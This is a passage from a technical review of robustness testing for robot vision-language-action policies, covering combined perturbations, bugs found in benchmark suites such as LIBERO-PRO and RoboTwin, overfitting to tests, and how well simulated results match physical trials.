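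The paired results also show how much failures overlap. For five of the six policies, more states passed all six separate tests than would be expected if failures were independent. The difference was 4.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT at mild severity. If OpenVLA-OFT's failures also overlapped in LIBERO-Plus, the low scores that Fei and colleagues measured for pairs of perturbations probably do reflect interaction. The sixth policy, PredVLA, provides little evidence either way because rewording alone reduced its success to almost nothing, and it never exceeded 1.2% in the combined test.

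### What repeated runs rule out

Some of these changes in outcome could be due to chance, since three of the policies generate their actions partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara reran all 8,400 episodes for each of those three with a new seed. The share of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 percentage points and the share of compensated successes by at most 2.75, so chance in a single run does not explain the rates.

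Stable rates don't show that the same states change outcome each time, however. Tossing a biased coin for every episode would also produce stable rates. If VLA-JEPA's results in the separate and combined tests at mild severity had nothing to do with each other, the expected share of changed outcomes would be

$$0.88\times0.13+0.12\times0.87\approx 21.9\%$$

This is more than the 18.5% observed. Comparing the two runs state by state would show how many of the changes are repeatable. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't choose its actions at random, so this doubt applies less to its 27.25%. But when Li and colleagues reran that policy under unchanged conditions, the outcome still changed in 4% of episodes, and each comparison here depends on seven episodes.

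The net difference is better evidence of interaction, but mainly when it is negative, because random failures bias it upward. A state has to survive six separate tests but only one combined test. If a policy failed 2% of all episodes at random, whatever the conditions, a state would survive all six separate tests 88.6% of the time and the combined test 98% of the time, so combining perturbations would seem to help by 9 points. SmolVLA's gain of 5.5 points at medium severity could have arisen this way, and it was no longer statistically significant in the rerun. VLA-JEPA's loss of 11 points goes against this bias and held up in the rerun, while π0.5's loss of 7 points shrank to 3.

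### Everything at once in COLOSSEUM

COLOSSEUM has a test set that applies every available perturbation to the same scene. Pumacay and colleagues report that success on this set fell by at least 75% relative to the rate without perturbations, compared with 30% to 50% when perturbations were applied separately. PerAct, for example, fell from 34.5% to 6.4%, a relative drop of 81%.

Perturbations don't need to interact to cause such a large fall. If twelve independent changes each removed a tenth of a policy's successes, together they would remove 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 72%. COLOSSEUM doesn't match starting states across conditions, so its results can't separate failures that a single change would cause from those that only the combination causes.

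Pumacay and colleagues also trained PerAct on 100 demonstrations per task with all perturbations active. Its success rate in the combined condition rose by about 21 percentage points but remained below its nominal rate. They conclude that the perturbations make the tasks harder as well as unfamiliar. Another possible reason is that 100 demonstrations are too few to learn a task in such varied scenes.

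### How VLA-GAUGE chooses combinations

Applying everything at once can push every policy close to zero. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, looked for combinations that are harmful but still informative. They began with 268 parameter values for 11 factors, grouped into visual, spatial and control perturbations. Each value had to have its intended effect, leave the simulation stable and the task executable, and preserve the instruction, required skill and success criteria. They then narrowed the choice in four steps:

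1. They tested every value alone in 18 scenes with two reference policies, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, to find the most damaging settings.
2. They tested all seven possible combinations of the three categories and kept the most harmful one with one category, with two and with three.
3. Within each of these, they added factors one at a time, from the least harmful to the most, and stopped if both policies scored zero. This produced 15 candidates.
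4. From each sequence, they kept the candidate that did the most harm to both policies without reducing both to zero.

They ran 12 policies on the three resulting combinations in 270 scenes. The scores below measure how much of a policy's unperturbed performance remains, with 100 meaning no loss.

| Perturbations in the combination | Average score | π0.5 | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
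| Action noise, robot's starting pose | 16.5 | 43.0 | 52.4 | 14.1 |
| Action noise, object size, image shift, vertical camera change | 8.5 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| Action noise, object size, image shift, background, blocked parts of the image, light direction, colour of the placed object, image noise | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 7.7 |

A different policy leads in each row. Xiao and colleagues emphasize that the average falls as the number of categories rises from one to three, but the number of factors also rises, from two to four to eight, so the table can't show that mixing categories causes the drop. The selection also favors combinations that lower the success rates of π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, which puts those two at a disadvantage against the other ten. The policies average only 22.3% success in these scenes without any perturbation, so many had little room to get worse.

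The feasibility checks apply to single values, so they can miss two acceptable values that make a task impossible together. There is better evidence of feasibility for the four-factor combination. Xiao and colleagues chose 45 training scenes from those in which all 12 policies had failed, and collected 50 successful demonstrations in each by automated replay, which shows that the robot could do those tasks. They trained π0.5 further on these scenes and on altered versions of them, and its score under the same combination rose by 31.8 points in 11 held-out scenes. Training on LIBERO-Plus's single perturbations raised it by only 10.9 points, despite using more demonstrations. Some of that advantage is expected, because only the first set of demonstrations included the tested combination.

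### How quickly the combinations multiply

A suite with k factors, each either off or at one of L severity levels, has (L + 1)<sup>k</sup> possible settings. LIBERO-CTRL has six factors with three levels each, so it has 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, settings. Sawada and Kasahara tested 22 of them: the nominal condition, 18 single perturbations and three combinations of all six. When a policy fails only when perturbations are combined, their results can't identify which two or three changes are responsible.

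Larger suites have far more settings. The table shows how many episodes each policy would need if Chen and colleagues combined LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations, each at three levels, and ran their usual 200 episodes per setting.

| Perturbations active at once | Settings | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 66 | 13,200 |
| Two | 2,079 | 415,800 |
| Three | 41,580 | 8.3 million |
| Any number | 17.6 trillion | 3.5 quadrillion |

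*vla-eval* ran 2,000 LIBERO episodes in 18 minutes. At that speed, testing all the pairs would take about two and a half days, all the triples about 52 days, and every setting 60 million years.

Software testers face the same problem and often use covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination of values for any two factors. Three perturbations that can each be on or off have eight possible settings, but four are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair: one with none active, and one with each of the three pairs active. *OGAM* (2026) uses this method to choose instructions for testing VLAs and reduces 234 candidates to 90. A covering array for LIBERO-CTRL's six axes would need slightly more than 16 settings, fewer than the 22 LIBERO-CTRL tests now.

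The method assumes that a few factors are enough to trigger most failures, as *TestifAI* (2026) points out. In the example with three perturbations, the four tests never activate all three at once, so they would miss a failure that needs all three. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, therefore judges a reduced set of tests by how many of the full set's failures it finds, as well as by its coverage. A robot suite could do the same on a few tasks small enough to test completely.

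Covering arrays also work best for software that either fails or doesn't under a given setting. A robot policy instead has a success rate, which takes many episodes to estimate. Testing one setting per pair also doesn't separate that pair's effect from those of the other active perturbations. Drawing settings at random gives a fair estimate of average success over all of them, but it easily misses rare, severe failures. If a policy always failed in just one of LIBERO-CTRL's 4,096 settings, 200 random draws would have about a 5% chance of including it.

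## Audits of the shared suites: bugs, shortcuts and fitting to the test

A shared suite's code sets the instruction a policy receives, places the objects and determines which episodes count as successes. A mistake in any of these steps can change every group's scores without causing a crash. Auditors have found such mistakes in several suites, including LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. They have also checked whether policies can score well without the abilities those scores seem to measure.

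### Faster policies that scored too well

Some methods speed up a VLA without new training by skipping or reusing part of its computation. The faster policy only approximates the original, so it should do about as well or slightly worse. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) began with the observation that it scored higher on some tasks. Either the approximation really helped, or the benchmark did not test the two policies on equal terms.

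They compared π0.5 with three accelerated versions, which ran 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast. They logged the positions of the objects and the gripper rather than recording a video of every episode, which would have raised the running time from 86 to 160 seconds per episode. They then plotted these paths together with the checker's acceptance region, the set of positions that the code counts as success. The checker may have counted a failure as a success if an object entered the region while the gripper was far away, or a success as a failure if the robot did what the instruction asked and the object still lay outside the region. They watched videos only where a plot looked wrong, then read the code to find the cause and searched for the same kind of fault elsewhere.

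They covered seven benchmarks (LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin, RoboCasa, VLABench and RoboDojo) and found 22 bugs. Nine are mismatches between the instruction, the checker and the demonstrations, six are errors in setting up the instruction or the scene, and seven prevent a run from being repeated under the same conditions. They also describe four design limitations, where the code works as intended but the results can mislead. Some checkers ignore how the robot reached the goal, some depend on an arbitrary distance threshold, many objects have implausible masses, and the simulator can smooth out jerky commands.

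### The wrong instruction

In one LIBERO-PRO task, the policy receives the instruction "turn on the stove", but the checker passes the episode only if the stove is off, so a policy that follows the instruction fails. LIBERO-PRO creates a changed task by rewriting the goal and the instruction inside a LIBERO task file without renaming the file. The loading software takes the instruction from the file's name, so the policy receives the old instruction while the checker uses the new goal.

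Chen and colleagues changed the software to read the instruction inside the file. π0.5's success rate then rose from 0.4% to 53.2% on Spatial-Task, the changed tasks built from LIBERO-Spatial. It rose from 0% to 10.6% on the matching subset for LIBERO-Object and from 8.6% to 20.0% on the one for LIBERO-Goal. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) describes the same fault, which the pair found while testing their own policy. The paper cites a re-evaluation of π0.5 from the project's issue page that gives 53%, 10% and 22% for the same three subsets. Over all four suites, π0.5's average on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26%.

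This undermines part of what LIBERO-PRO seemed to show. Zhou and colleagues took the near-zero scores on changed tasks as evidence of memorised movements, but a policy that followed the old instruction would also have scored near zero. Their test with an instruction of random letters has the same weakness if it used the usual loader, because the letters may never have reached the policy. The results for moved objects are less affected, since correcting the instruction changed π0.5's success there by at most five points. The finding that rewording doesn't harm π0.5 also stands, since the policy still scores 96% when it actually receives the new wording.

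LIBERO-Plus has a related bug. Its file names include camera views and starting-state numbers, and the loader passes these to the policy as part of the instruction. A test that is supposed to change only the camera therefore changes the instruction too. Without the extra text, π0.5's success in the camera test on LIBERO-Object rose from 84.3% to 92.4%. Since π0.5 succeeds in nearly all unperturbed LIBERO-Object episodes, roughly half of the drop in success came from the text. The bug might also explain some of the difference between π0's moved-camera results in LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-RIG, but only if it affected the runs by Fei and colleagues.

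### Floating objects and seeds that don't fix the scene

LIBERO-PRO's background test moves a task to another room. The code saves the new starting states in one folder and loads them from another, so the new scene can start with the old object positions. When a kitchen replaces a living-room table, the objects start in mid-air, fall and bounce off the table. No policy can then complete the task, but the failures look like sensitivity to backgrounds.

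Singh and Kanjilal found more impossible scenes in LIBERO-PRO's test of how far an object can be moved before a policy fails. They also worked out that each 0.1 in the test's undefined units is 7 cm, so OpenVLA and π0 failed beyond 14 cm, not 20 cm, and π0.5 beyond about 28 cm. At the largest distance, 35 cm, half of the episodes are impossible because the object is out of the arm's reach, the basket is off the table or the file doesn't load. For one direction at that distance, excluding the impossible episodes raised the score of one of their own policies from 44.5% to 83%, while π0.5 scored zero either way.

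RoboTwin's bug is harder to notice because every scene looks normal. Its code scatters clutter on the table within set bounds, but each episode alters those bounds and the changes add up, so the clutter's positions depend on how many episodes have already run. If a run crashes and restarts halfway, it gets different scenes from an uninterrupted run with the same seed. The episode seed also doesn't control which wording of the instruction the policy receives. Storing the final positions and wording in a manifest would avoid both problems.

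### A bottle in the bin and a one-gram hammer

One RoboTwin task asks the robot to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin beside the table. An accelerated version of π0.5 knocked the bottle off the table without grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the acceptance region. The checker recorded a success because it tests only where the bottle ends up. Chen and colleagues changed the checker to require the gripper to have been above the bin during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered, about how long the fall takes. The accelerated version's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%.

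The simulated objects can be unrealistically light. RoboTwin's hammer weighs 1 g, and most of the movable objects that the team checked have a default mass of 10 g. LIBERO calculates most masses from an object's shape and a density one tenth that of water, so a dinner plate weighs 11.5 g. The table shows how π0.5 and its fastest accelerated version performed when the team used more realistic masses.

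| Task | Mass before and after | π0.5 | Fastest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer (RoboTwin) | 1 g, 600 g | 79%, 27% | 87%, 19% |
| Place a fan on a pad (RoboTwin) | 10 g, 600 g | 40%, 38% | 61%, 33% |
| Put a mug in a microwave (LIBERO) | 31 g, 300 g | 94%, 60% | 98%, 56% |
| Place two mugs (LIBERO) | 16 g, 250 g | 98%, 88% | 94%, 82% |
| Push a plate (LIBERO) | 12 g, 150 g | 100%, 86% | 100%, 90% |

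A grasp near the edge held the light fan in one episode, but the heavier fan slipped out of the same grasp. Some of the drops in success come from training, because the policies learned from demonstrations with the light objects. After further training with the heavier fan, π0.5's success rate on that task rose from 38% to 53%.

Such errors are a particular problem for robustness tests, which usually vary a property around its nominal value. A test that changed the hammer's mass by up to 50% in each direction would never use a hammer heavier than 1.5 g.

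### Whether the repairs change rankings

Chen and colleagues emphasise that their repairs reversed some rankings. On Spatial-Task, the original π0.5 moved from joint last to first, but the four versions were within 0.2 points of each other before the repair and within one point after it. One point is five episodes in 500, so neither ranking means much. The important result is that all four versions gained more than 50 points.

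With the heavier fan, the original went from 21 points behind the fastest version to five points ahead. RoboTwin's percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests 100 episodes per test. With that many episodes, chance would rarely produce a 21-point gap but could easily produce a five-point one. The team had also looked for tasks on which the accelerated versions did surprisingly well, so those versions' advantage would probably have shrunk somewhat in any new run.

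Repairing a checker avoids that problem because the old and new checkers can score the same recorded episodes. In a task that asks the robot to put a shoe on a mat, RoboTwin's checker also required the toe to point in a direction the instruction didn't mention. Without that condition, π0.5's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while the fastest accelerated version's rose only from 68% to 69%. The accelerated version had more often copied the toe direction in the demonstrations.

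*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for checker errors more systematically. Its software uses a language model to compare each instruction with the checker's code and predict situations in which the two disagree. The model then creates each situation in the simulator and runs the unmodified checker. A second model, which isn't given the code, judges from pictures whether the robot has done the task. In 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the software found 61 defects, each confirmed by two people. Forty of them pass an unfinished task, and 21 reject a finished one. Auditing a task cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes on average.

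The team then repaired the checkers and scored the same episodes with both the original and repaired versions. RoboTwin scores fell by 2.7 to 3.9 points, while RoboDojo scores rose by 0.9 to 9.1 points. The RoboDojo and RoboCasa365 reruns included only tasks with known defects, so the effect on the full benchmarks would be smaller. No policy changed rank, though on RoboDojo the second-placed policy came within one episode of the first.

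This result is compatible with the reversals Chen and colleagues found. Song and colleagues averaged over many tasks and compared policies whose scores were mostly far apart, while Chen and colleagues compared close variants of one policy, often on tasks where something already looked odd. A checker error can matter a lot on a single task. In RoboTwin's "click bell" task, X-VLA's score fell from 95% to 20% under the repaired checker because its gripper had usually stopped above the bell without touching it. Another policy kept all of its successes.

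Subtracting a perturbed success rate from a nominal one cancels a checker error only if the error affects both rates equally. For example, if dim light made a policy stop 1 cm short of the bell, the original checker would still count the attempt as a success, and the policy would appear robust to lighting.

### A high LIBERO score without reading the instruction

Even a benchmark without bugs can measure less than people assume. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the small policy whose checkpoints they compared on LIBERO-Long. It has 0.09 billion parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion. It combines a pretrained image encoder with a small network that outputs actions, and has no language encoder or pretraining on robot data. It receives the task's number instead of the instruction and looks up a learned code for that task. This works because LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed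 public list.

| Benchmark | Small policy | Best published |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, tested in an unfamiliar scene | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, uncluttered scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

The LIBERO scores come from the best checkpoints. With the final checkpoints, the average falls from 97.6% to 95.1%, still far above OpenVLA's 76.5%. On RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa, which vary objects and scenes much more, the small policy scores far below the best policies.

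Jiang and colleagues don't conclude that high-scoring VLAs fail to understand instructions. A capable policy would also score well on LIBERO. But a high nominal score can't distinguish that policy from one that looks up a task number, or from one that ignores its instructions, as OpenVLA-OFT seemed to do in the tests with blank ones.

### Redrawn blocks and fresh starting states

In CALVIN's training data, the coloured blocks start at many positions and angles, but the usual test always uses the same ones. Jiang and colleagues drew the test positions and angles from the training range instead and changed nothing else. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks per five-task chain to 3.14 (95% interval for the drop, 0.89 to 1.16), and the share of chains it completed in full fell from 70.9% to 45.9%. GR-1's average fell from 3.24 to 2.50, and that of RoboFlamingo, an older policy, fell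 from 2.37 to 1.87.

Since the new positions are no more unusual than those in training, Jiang and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, meaning that policies have become too closely adapted to the test. Developers could cause this without training on the test, by keeping the designs and checkpoints that score best on it. Jiang and colleagues note that newer policies lose more, but the losses are much closer as a share of each policy's score, at 25% for X-VLA, 23% for GR-1 and 21% for RoboFlamingo. The fixed positions may instead be easier for every policy. Under either explanation, 4.17 overstates how well X-VLA handles blocks in ordinary positions.

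Years of testing on LIBERO's 50 stored starting states per task may also have led researchers to policies that suit those particular states. Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO's own generator to create new starting states and ran three policies for 10,000 episodes each. One policy's success rate fell by 0.62 points, π0.5's fell by 0.14 and the third's rose by 0.30, all differences that could be due to chance. New chains of tasks on CALVIN changed the average number of tasks completed by at most 0.11.

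This is encouraging for suites with fixed manifests. But the new LIBERO states come from the same narrow range as the old ones, so testing on them can't show whether a policy depends on that range.

### Training data close to the test

SimplerEnv simulates a physical robot arm, and the policies tested on it usually learn from recordings of that arm. A high score suggests that a policy can cope with the difference between the physical arm and the simulated one only if the policy learned from those recordings. SimplerEnv doesn't restrict the training data, so a developer can avoid that difference by training on simulated data.

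Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy with 22 million parameters for each of four tasks. Each policy learned from 120 scripted demonstrations in the same simulator, with the objects shifted by only about 2.5 mm and turned by up to 15 degrees from their test positions. Together the policies succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes, one fewer than X-VLA's published total. The team's other small policy, trained on the usual physical recordings, never succeeded. The team adjusted the scripted demonstrations until the method worked, so the result shows only that such a score is possible.

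COLOSSEUM's leaderboard prevents this by requiring everyone to train on the same demonstrations, but newer perturbed suites often let developers choose their training data, and developers have started to optimise for these suites. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of VLANeXt, a recent VLA, tried many designs and kept the combination that did best on LIBERO-Plus. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO-Pro & LIBERO-Plus Benchmark* explains how to train policies by trial and error inside both suites. If a policy has practised in a suite's altered scenes, its score there is weak evidence of how well it handles changes it hasn't met.

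Singh and Kanjilal took more care to keep training and test apart. They rearranged LIBERO's scenes by general rules and used none of LIBERO-PRO's layouts. They still varied most of the properties that LIBERO-PRO tests (positions, tables and wording), but not colours or textures. When object appearance changed in the longer tasks, their two policies scored 45% and 48%, against 92% for π0.5. Testing on a second suite with different perturbations is a better check, and Cui and colleagues did this with the policy trained on LIBERO-Plus.

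### Repairs for everyone, and scores that no longer match

Public code gives shared suites an important advantage over one-off tests. Anyone could read LIBERO-PRO's loader and see where the instruction came from, and a user reported the problem on the project's page in 2025. A maintainer replied that the fix was to read the instruction from the task itself. Chen and colleagues have submitted their repairs to the benchmarks' developers, and Song and colleagues have released their repaired checkers. Readers of the humanoid study by Cha and colleagues have no such way to resolve its conflicting friction ranges.

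But an error in a shared suite can affect every paper that uses the suite until someone finds it. LIBERO-PRO's leaderboard lists six earlier VLAs, and none scores above 10% on any suite's changed tasks. If all six ran with the faulty loader, their low scores are largely the result of that one error, not six separate confirmations of the same weakness.

A repair doesn't correct scores already published, either. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't determine which instruction each leaderboard entry had received. One of their policies scores 52% on changed tasks. Its lead over π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO is 51 points using the leaderboard's figure of 1%, but 26 points using the re-evaluation with the correct instruction.

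Updating an old score is easiest when only the checker has changed, because researchers can run the new checker on saved episodes. Even then, the recordings may be too short, because most benchmarks stop an episode at the first success. Song and colleagues require the goal to hold for a full second, so they had to let the robot continue past the point where the original checker would have stopped it. If a repair changes the instruction, the scene or the physics, researchers have to run the policy again.

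Software updates can also change scores even if the benchmark's code doesn't change. LIBERO doesn't specify a version of MuJoCo, the physics simulator it uses, and different versions draw slightly different images. On one task with a bowl, π0.5 succeeded 62% of the time with version 3.8.1 and 88% with version 3.3.2, a difference as large as many deliberate perturbations cause.

Chen and colleagues therefore list the exact revision of every benchmark they used. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of errors in simulated contact, stores the seed and the motor commands for every physics step so its results can be replayed exactly. Developers could also run a few reference policies on the old and new versions of a suite to measure how much a repair changes scores. But they couldn't use the average change to convert old scores, because the same repair can lower one policy's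 score on a task by 75 points and leave another's unchanged.

### What a success rate misses

Even a correct checker records only whether the robot succeeded, not how. Higham and colleagues measured how long successful episodes on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus took, how much the gripper opened and closed, and how jerky the arm's movement was. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk can wear out a robot. In one example, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which counts as an ordinary success.

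On LIBERO-Spatial with a changed camera, π0.5 and VLANeXt have almost the same success rate, but their successful episodes changed by very different amounts compared with the nominal condition.

| Measure | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with a changed camera | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Change in average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Change in gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

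Across all the policies, suites and perturbations in the study, larger drops in success tended to accompany larger changes in behaviour, but the correlations were moderate, at 0.56 for gripper movement and 0.43 for average jerk. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt under four kinds of perturbation, but its jerk increased more under each.

A larger change in behaviour doesn't always mean a worse policy. If π0.5 misses a grasp, tries again and succeeds, the episode raises its average duration and gripper movement. If a policy gives up after the first miss, the episode fails and doesn't count towards its averages. Higham and colleagues suggest that policies losing the ability to recover could explain why successful episodes sometimes became more alike under perturbation. Comparing only the scenes in which both policies succeeded would partly correct for this selection effect.

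Combining success and smoothness into one number requires another arbitrary choice. Chen and colleagues ranked their four versions of π0.5 by smoothness in each episode and gave each success 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 points, from smoothest to least smooth. In an object-scanning task, the original policy succeeded in 31% of episodes and scored 31.0, while ProbeFlow, an accelerated version, succeeded in 36% and scored 14.4. Those scores imply that the original ranked first, and ProbeFlow last, in practically every episode they completed. If last place had been worth 0.9 points instead of 0.4, ProbeFlow would have scored 32.4 and beaten the original.

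The score uses the policy's commands rather than the arm's movement because RoboTwin's simulator adjusts the timing of each path, which can hide rough commands. When the robot had to pick up two bottles, ProbeFlow's commands were 2.16 times as jerky as the original policy's, but the simulated arm moved slightly more smoothly. On a physical robot, ProbeFlow's movement was 1.43 times as jerky as the original's.

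## Matched simulated and physical trials

A simulator can give repeatable results that don't match the physical world. RoboTwin, for example, has a hammer that weighs one gram. Researchers therefore run policies both in simulation and on physical robots and compare the results. They can compare average success, which matters for choosing between policies, or the effect of a particular change, such as moving the camera. Robustness studies need to compare the effects of such changes, but most published evidence concerns average success.

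### How SIMPLER matches a simulator to a robot

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, the method behind the SimplerEnv benchmark. The researchers took policies trained on recordings of two physical robots, Google's robot and a WidowX arm, and tested them in simulated versions of those robots' usual test scenes, although SimplerEnv doesn't require training on physical recordings. They wanted the simulator to rank policies correctly and didn't expect it to reproduce each success rate.

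The simulated arm first has to respond to commands as the physical one does. Li and colleagues adjust it in three steps:

1. They take a few recorded demonstrations, which contain both the commands and the path the gripper followed.
2. They replay the commands in the simulator and compare the two paths.
3. They search for the joint stiffness and damping that bring the paths closest together, and repeat the search twice over narrower ranges.

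If x<sub>i</sub> and x′<sub>i</sub> are the recorded and simulated gripper positions at step i, and θ<sub>i</sub> is the angle between the two gripper orientations, the search minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(\lVert x_i-x'_i\rVert+\frac{\theta_i}{2}\right)$$

Before this adjustment, a replayed demonstration missed the drink can it was supposed to pick up. Afterwards it succeeded.

The simulated images also have to match the real ones. Li and colleagues take a photograph of the real scene, erase the robot and the movable objects, and paste the simulated robot and objects over it. They project photographs of the real objects onto the simulated ones and recolour the simulated arm. The Google arm's apparent colour changes as it moves, so they average results over four versions of the arm's colour.

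### Two measures of agreement

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the pairs of simulated and physical success rates lie to a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Li and colleagues added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which counts wrongly ordered policies by how much the mistake matters. For each policy i, it takes the largest physical gap to any policy j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and averages these gaps over all N policies:

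$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,i\text{ and }j\text{ are in the wrong order}\,]$$

R is the physical success rate, and the last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. The table shows six checkpoints, each of which made 75 physical attempts to pick up a drink can. Three come from different stages in the training of RT-1, a policy from Google.

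| Checkpoint | Physical success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The simulator reverses the order of the top three checkpoints. The largest resulting gap is 6.7 points for each of the two better-trained RT-1 checkpoints and 5.4 points for RT-2-X. The other three checkpoints have no rank violations. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is therefore (6.7 + 6.7 + 5.4)/6, or 3.1 points, which Li and colleagues write as 0.031.

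The correlation between simulated and physical results is 0.976, although the simulator underestimates one checkpoint by 21 points. The correlation is high partly because the checkpoints range from nearly useless to very good. Without the two weakest, it falls to 0.62, which is the more relevant figure for a researcher comparing two strong policies.

Across three kinds of task on the Google robot, r averages 0.92 and the MMRV averages 0.056. Choosing checkpoints by how well they predict the actions in recorded demonstrations, as developers often do, works far worse, with an r of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. The WidowX evidence is thinner because only three policies were tested. Their correlation for stacking blocks is 1.00, but only one policy succeeded on the physical robot, in 3 of its 24 attempts.

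In a test with three policies that opened and closed drawers, a photographic background alone didn't improve the MMRV, and adding realistic drawers without a realistic arm made it worse. The MMRV improved only when the background, drawers and arm all matched the real ones. Physical properties affected the ranking less than appearance did. Li and colleagues varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 g and also changed the gripper's friction, and r stayed above 0.95. Success rates still changed by up to 15%, so a simulator with the wrong mass could rank policies well but poorly predict how a heavier can would affect any one of them.

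### Five visual changes and a roll of gift paper

To test robustness, Li and colleagues compared two versions of RT-1, one of them trained on artificially varied images. They changed five things in the simulator, averaged the results over two tasks, and checked them against physical results from the earlier study by Xie and colleagues. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

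| What changed | Ordinary RT-1, simulated | Ordinary RT-1, physical | RT-1 with varied images, simulated | RT-1 with varied images, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distracting objects | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

The correlation between simulated and physical results across the five changes is 0.83 for ordinary RT-1 and 0.97 for the other version. The camera is the biggest problem both in simulation and in the physical trials, and the size of its effect is about the same. But the simulator badly underestimates the effect of table texture on ordinary RT-1.

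The simulated figures also show only the size of each change, so a rise in success counts the same as an equal fall. New lighting raised the average simulated success of the two versions by about 6 and 4 points. The apparent agreement on the milder changes is therefore weak evidence that the simulator predicts losses.

Li and colleagues ran a better test after a surprising result in simulation. Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can ranged from 0% to 29.3% depending on the colour of the simulated arm, while RT-1-X's ranged only from 50.7% to 65.3%. Nobody had tested this on a physical robot, so the team wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to 0%, and RT-1-X's fell from 76.0% to 52.0%.

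The simulator revealed a weakness before anyone saw it in the laboratory, which is more convincing than a correlation calculated afterwards. How well its comparison of the two policies held up depends on the measure of robustness. RT-1-X kept 68% of its successes and Octo-Base kept none, but their success rates fell by similar amounts, 24 and 29 percentage points. The simulation results also suggested a smaller loss for RT-1-X than the gift paper caused, and the test covered only one task and two policies.

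### COLOSSEUM's printed objects

Pumacay and colleagues built physical versions of four of COLOSSEUM's 20 tasks: putting a part onto a square peg, sliding a block to a target, scooping with a spatula, and setting up a chessboard. They 3D-printed the objects from the simulated models and published the files so other laboratories can print the same ones.

They then reproduced the simulated perturbations by hand. They printed the objects in two more sizes and in two other colours and textures, swapped table mats and wallpaper, put extra objects on the table, moved the front camera to two new places, and lit the scene with a colour-changing spotlight. These changes cover all of the suite's 14 factors except friction and mass. Most physical factors have only two altered values, while the simulator has 213 textures and 20 colours.

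COLOSSEUM's simulated and physical results under perturbation have an R² of 0.614, meaning that the simulated results account for about 61% of the variation in the physical ones. Unlike most such figures, this one concerns perturbations directly. But Pumacay and colleagues trained the policies for their physical tests on new demonstrations collected on the robot, whereas SIMPLER runs the same checkpoint in both settings. COLOSSEUM's correlation is therefore evidence that a type of policy has similar weaknesses in simulation and on a physical robot, but it doesn't show how a particular checkpoint will behave.

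### RoboLab and the cameras that go with success

*RoboLab* also tests policies trained on physical recordings, all of which learned from the DROID recordings and none from the simulator. Its 120 simulated tasks take place in realistic new scenes rather than copies of a particular laboratory, with the cameras placed as they were on the DROID robots.

*RoboLab* checks its benchmark against results from RoboArena, a project in which seven institutions compare policies on physical robots without knowing which policy is which. RoboArena turns the outcomes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. Four policies have both an Elo rating and a *RoboLab* score. Their *RoboLab* scores, each from 1,200 simulated episodes, are 28.0% for π0.5, 15.5% for π0-FAST, 5.0% for π0 and 3.4% for PaliGemma.

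The two rankings are identical, so their Spearman (rank) correlation is 1.00. With four policies, a random order would match one time in 24. The last two policies are only 1.6 points apart, and swapping them would lower the correlation to 0.80. The Pearson correlation is 0.68. These results cover average performance on different tasks, not performance under perturbations.

*RoboLab*'s perturbation tests are entirely simulated and use two simple tasks, putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl. They turn the usual question around. Instead of asking how often a policy succeeds at each camera position, they ask which camera positions are common among its successes. By Bayes' rule,

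$$p(\theta\mid\text{success})\propto p(\text{success}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

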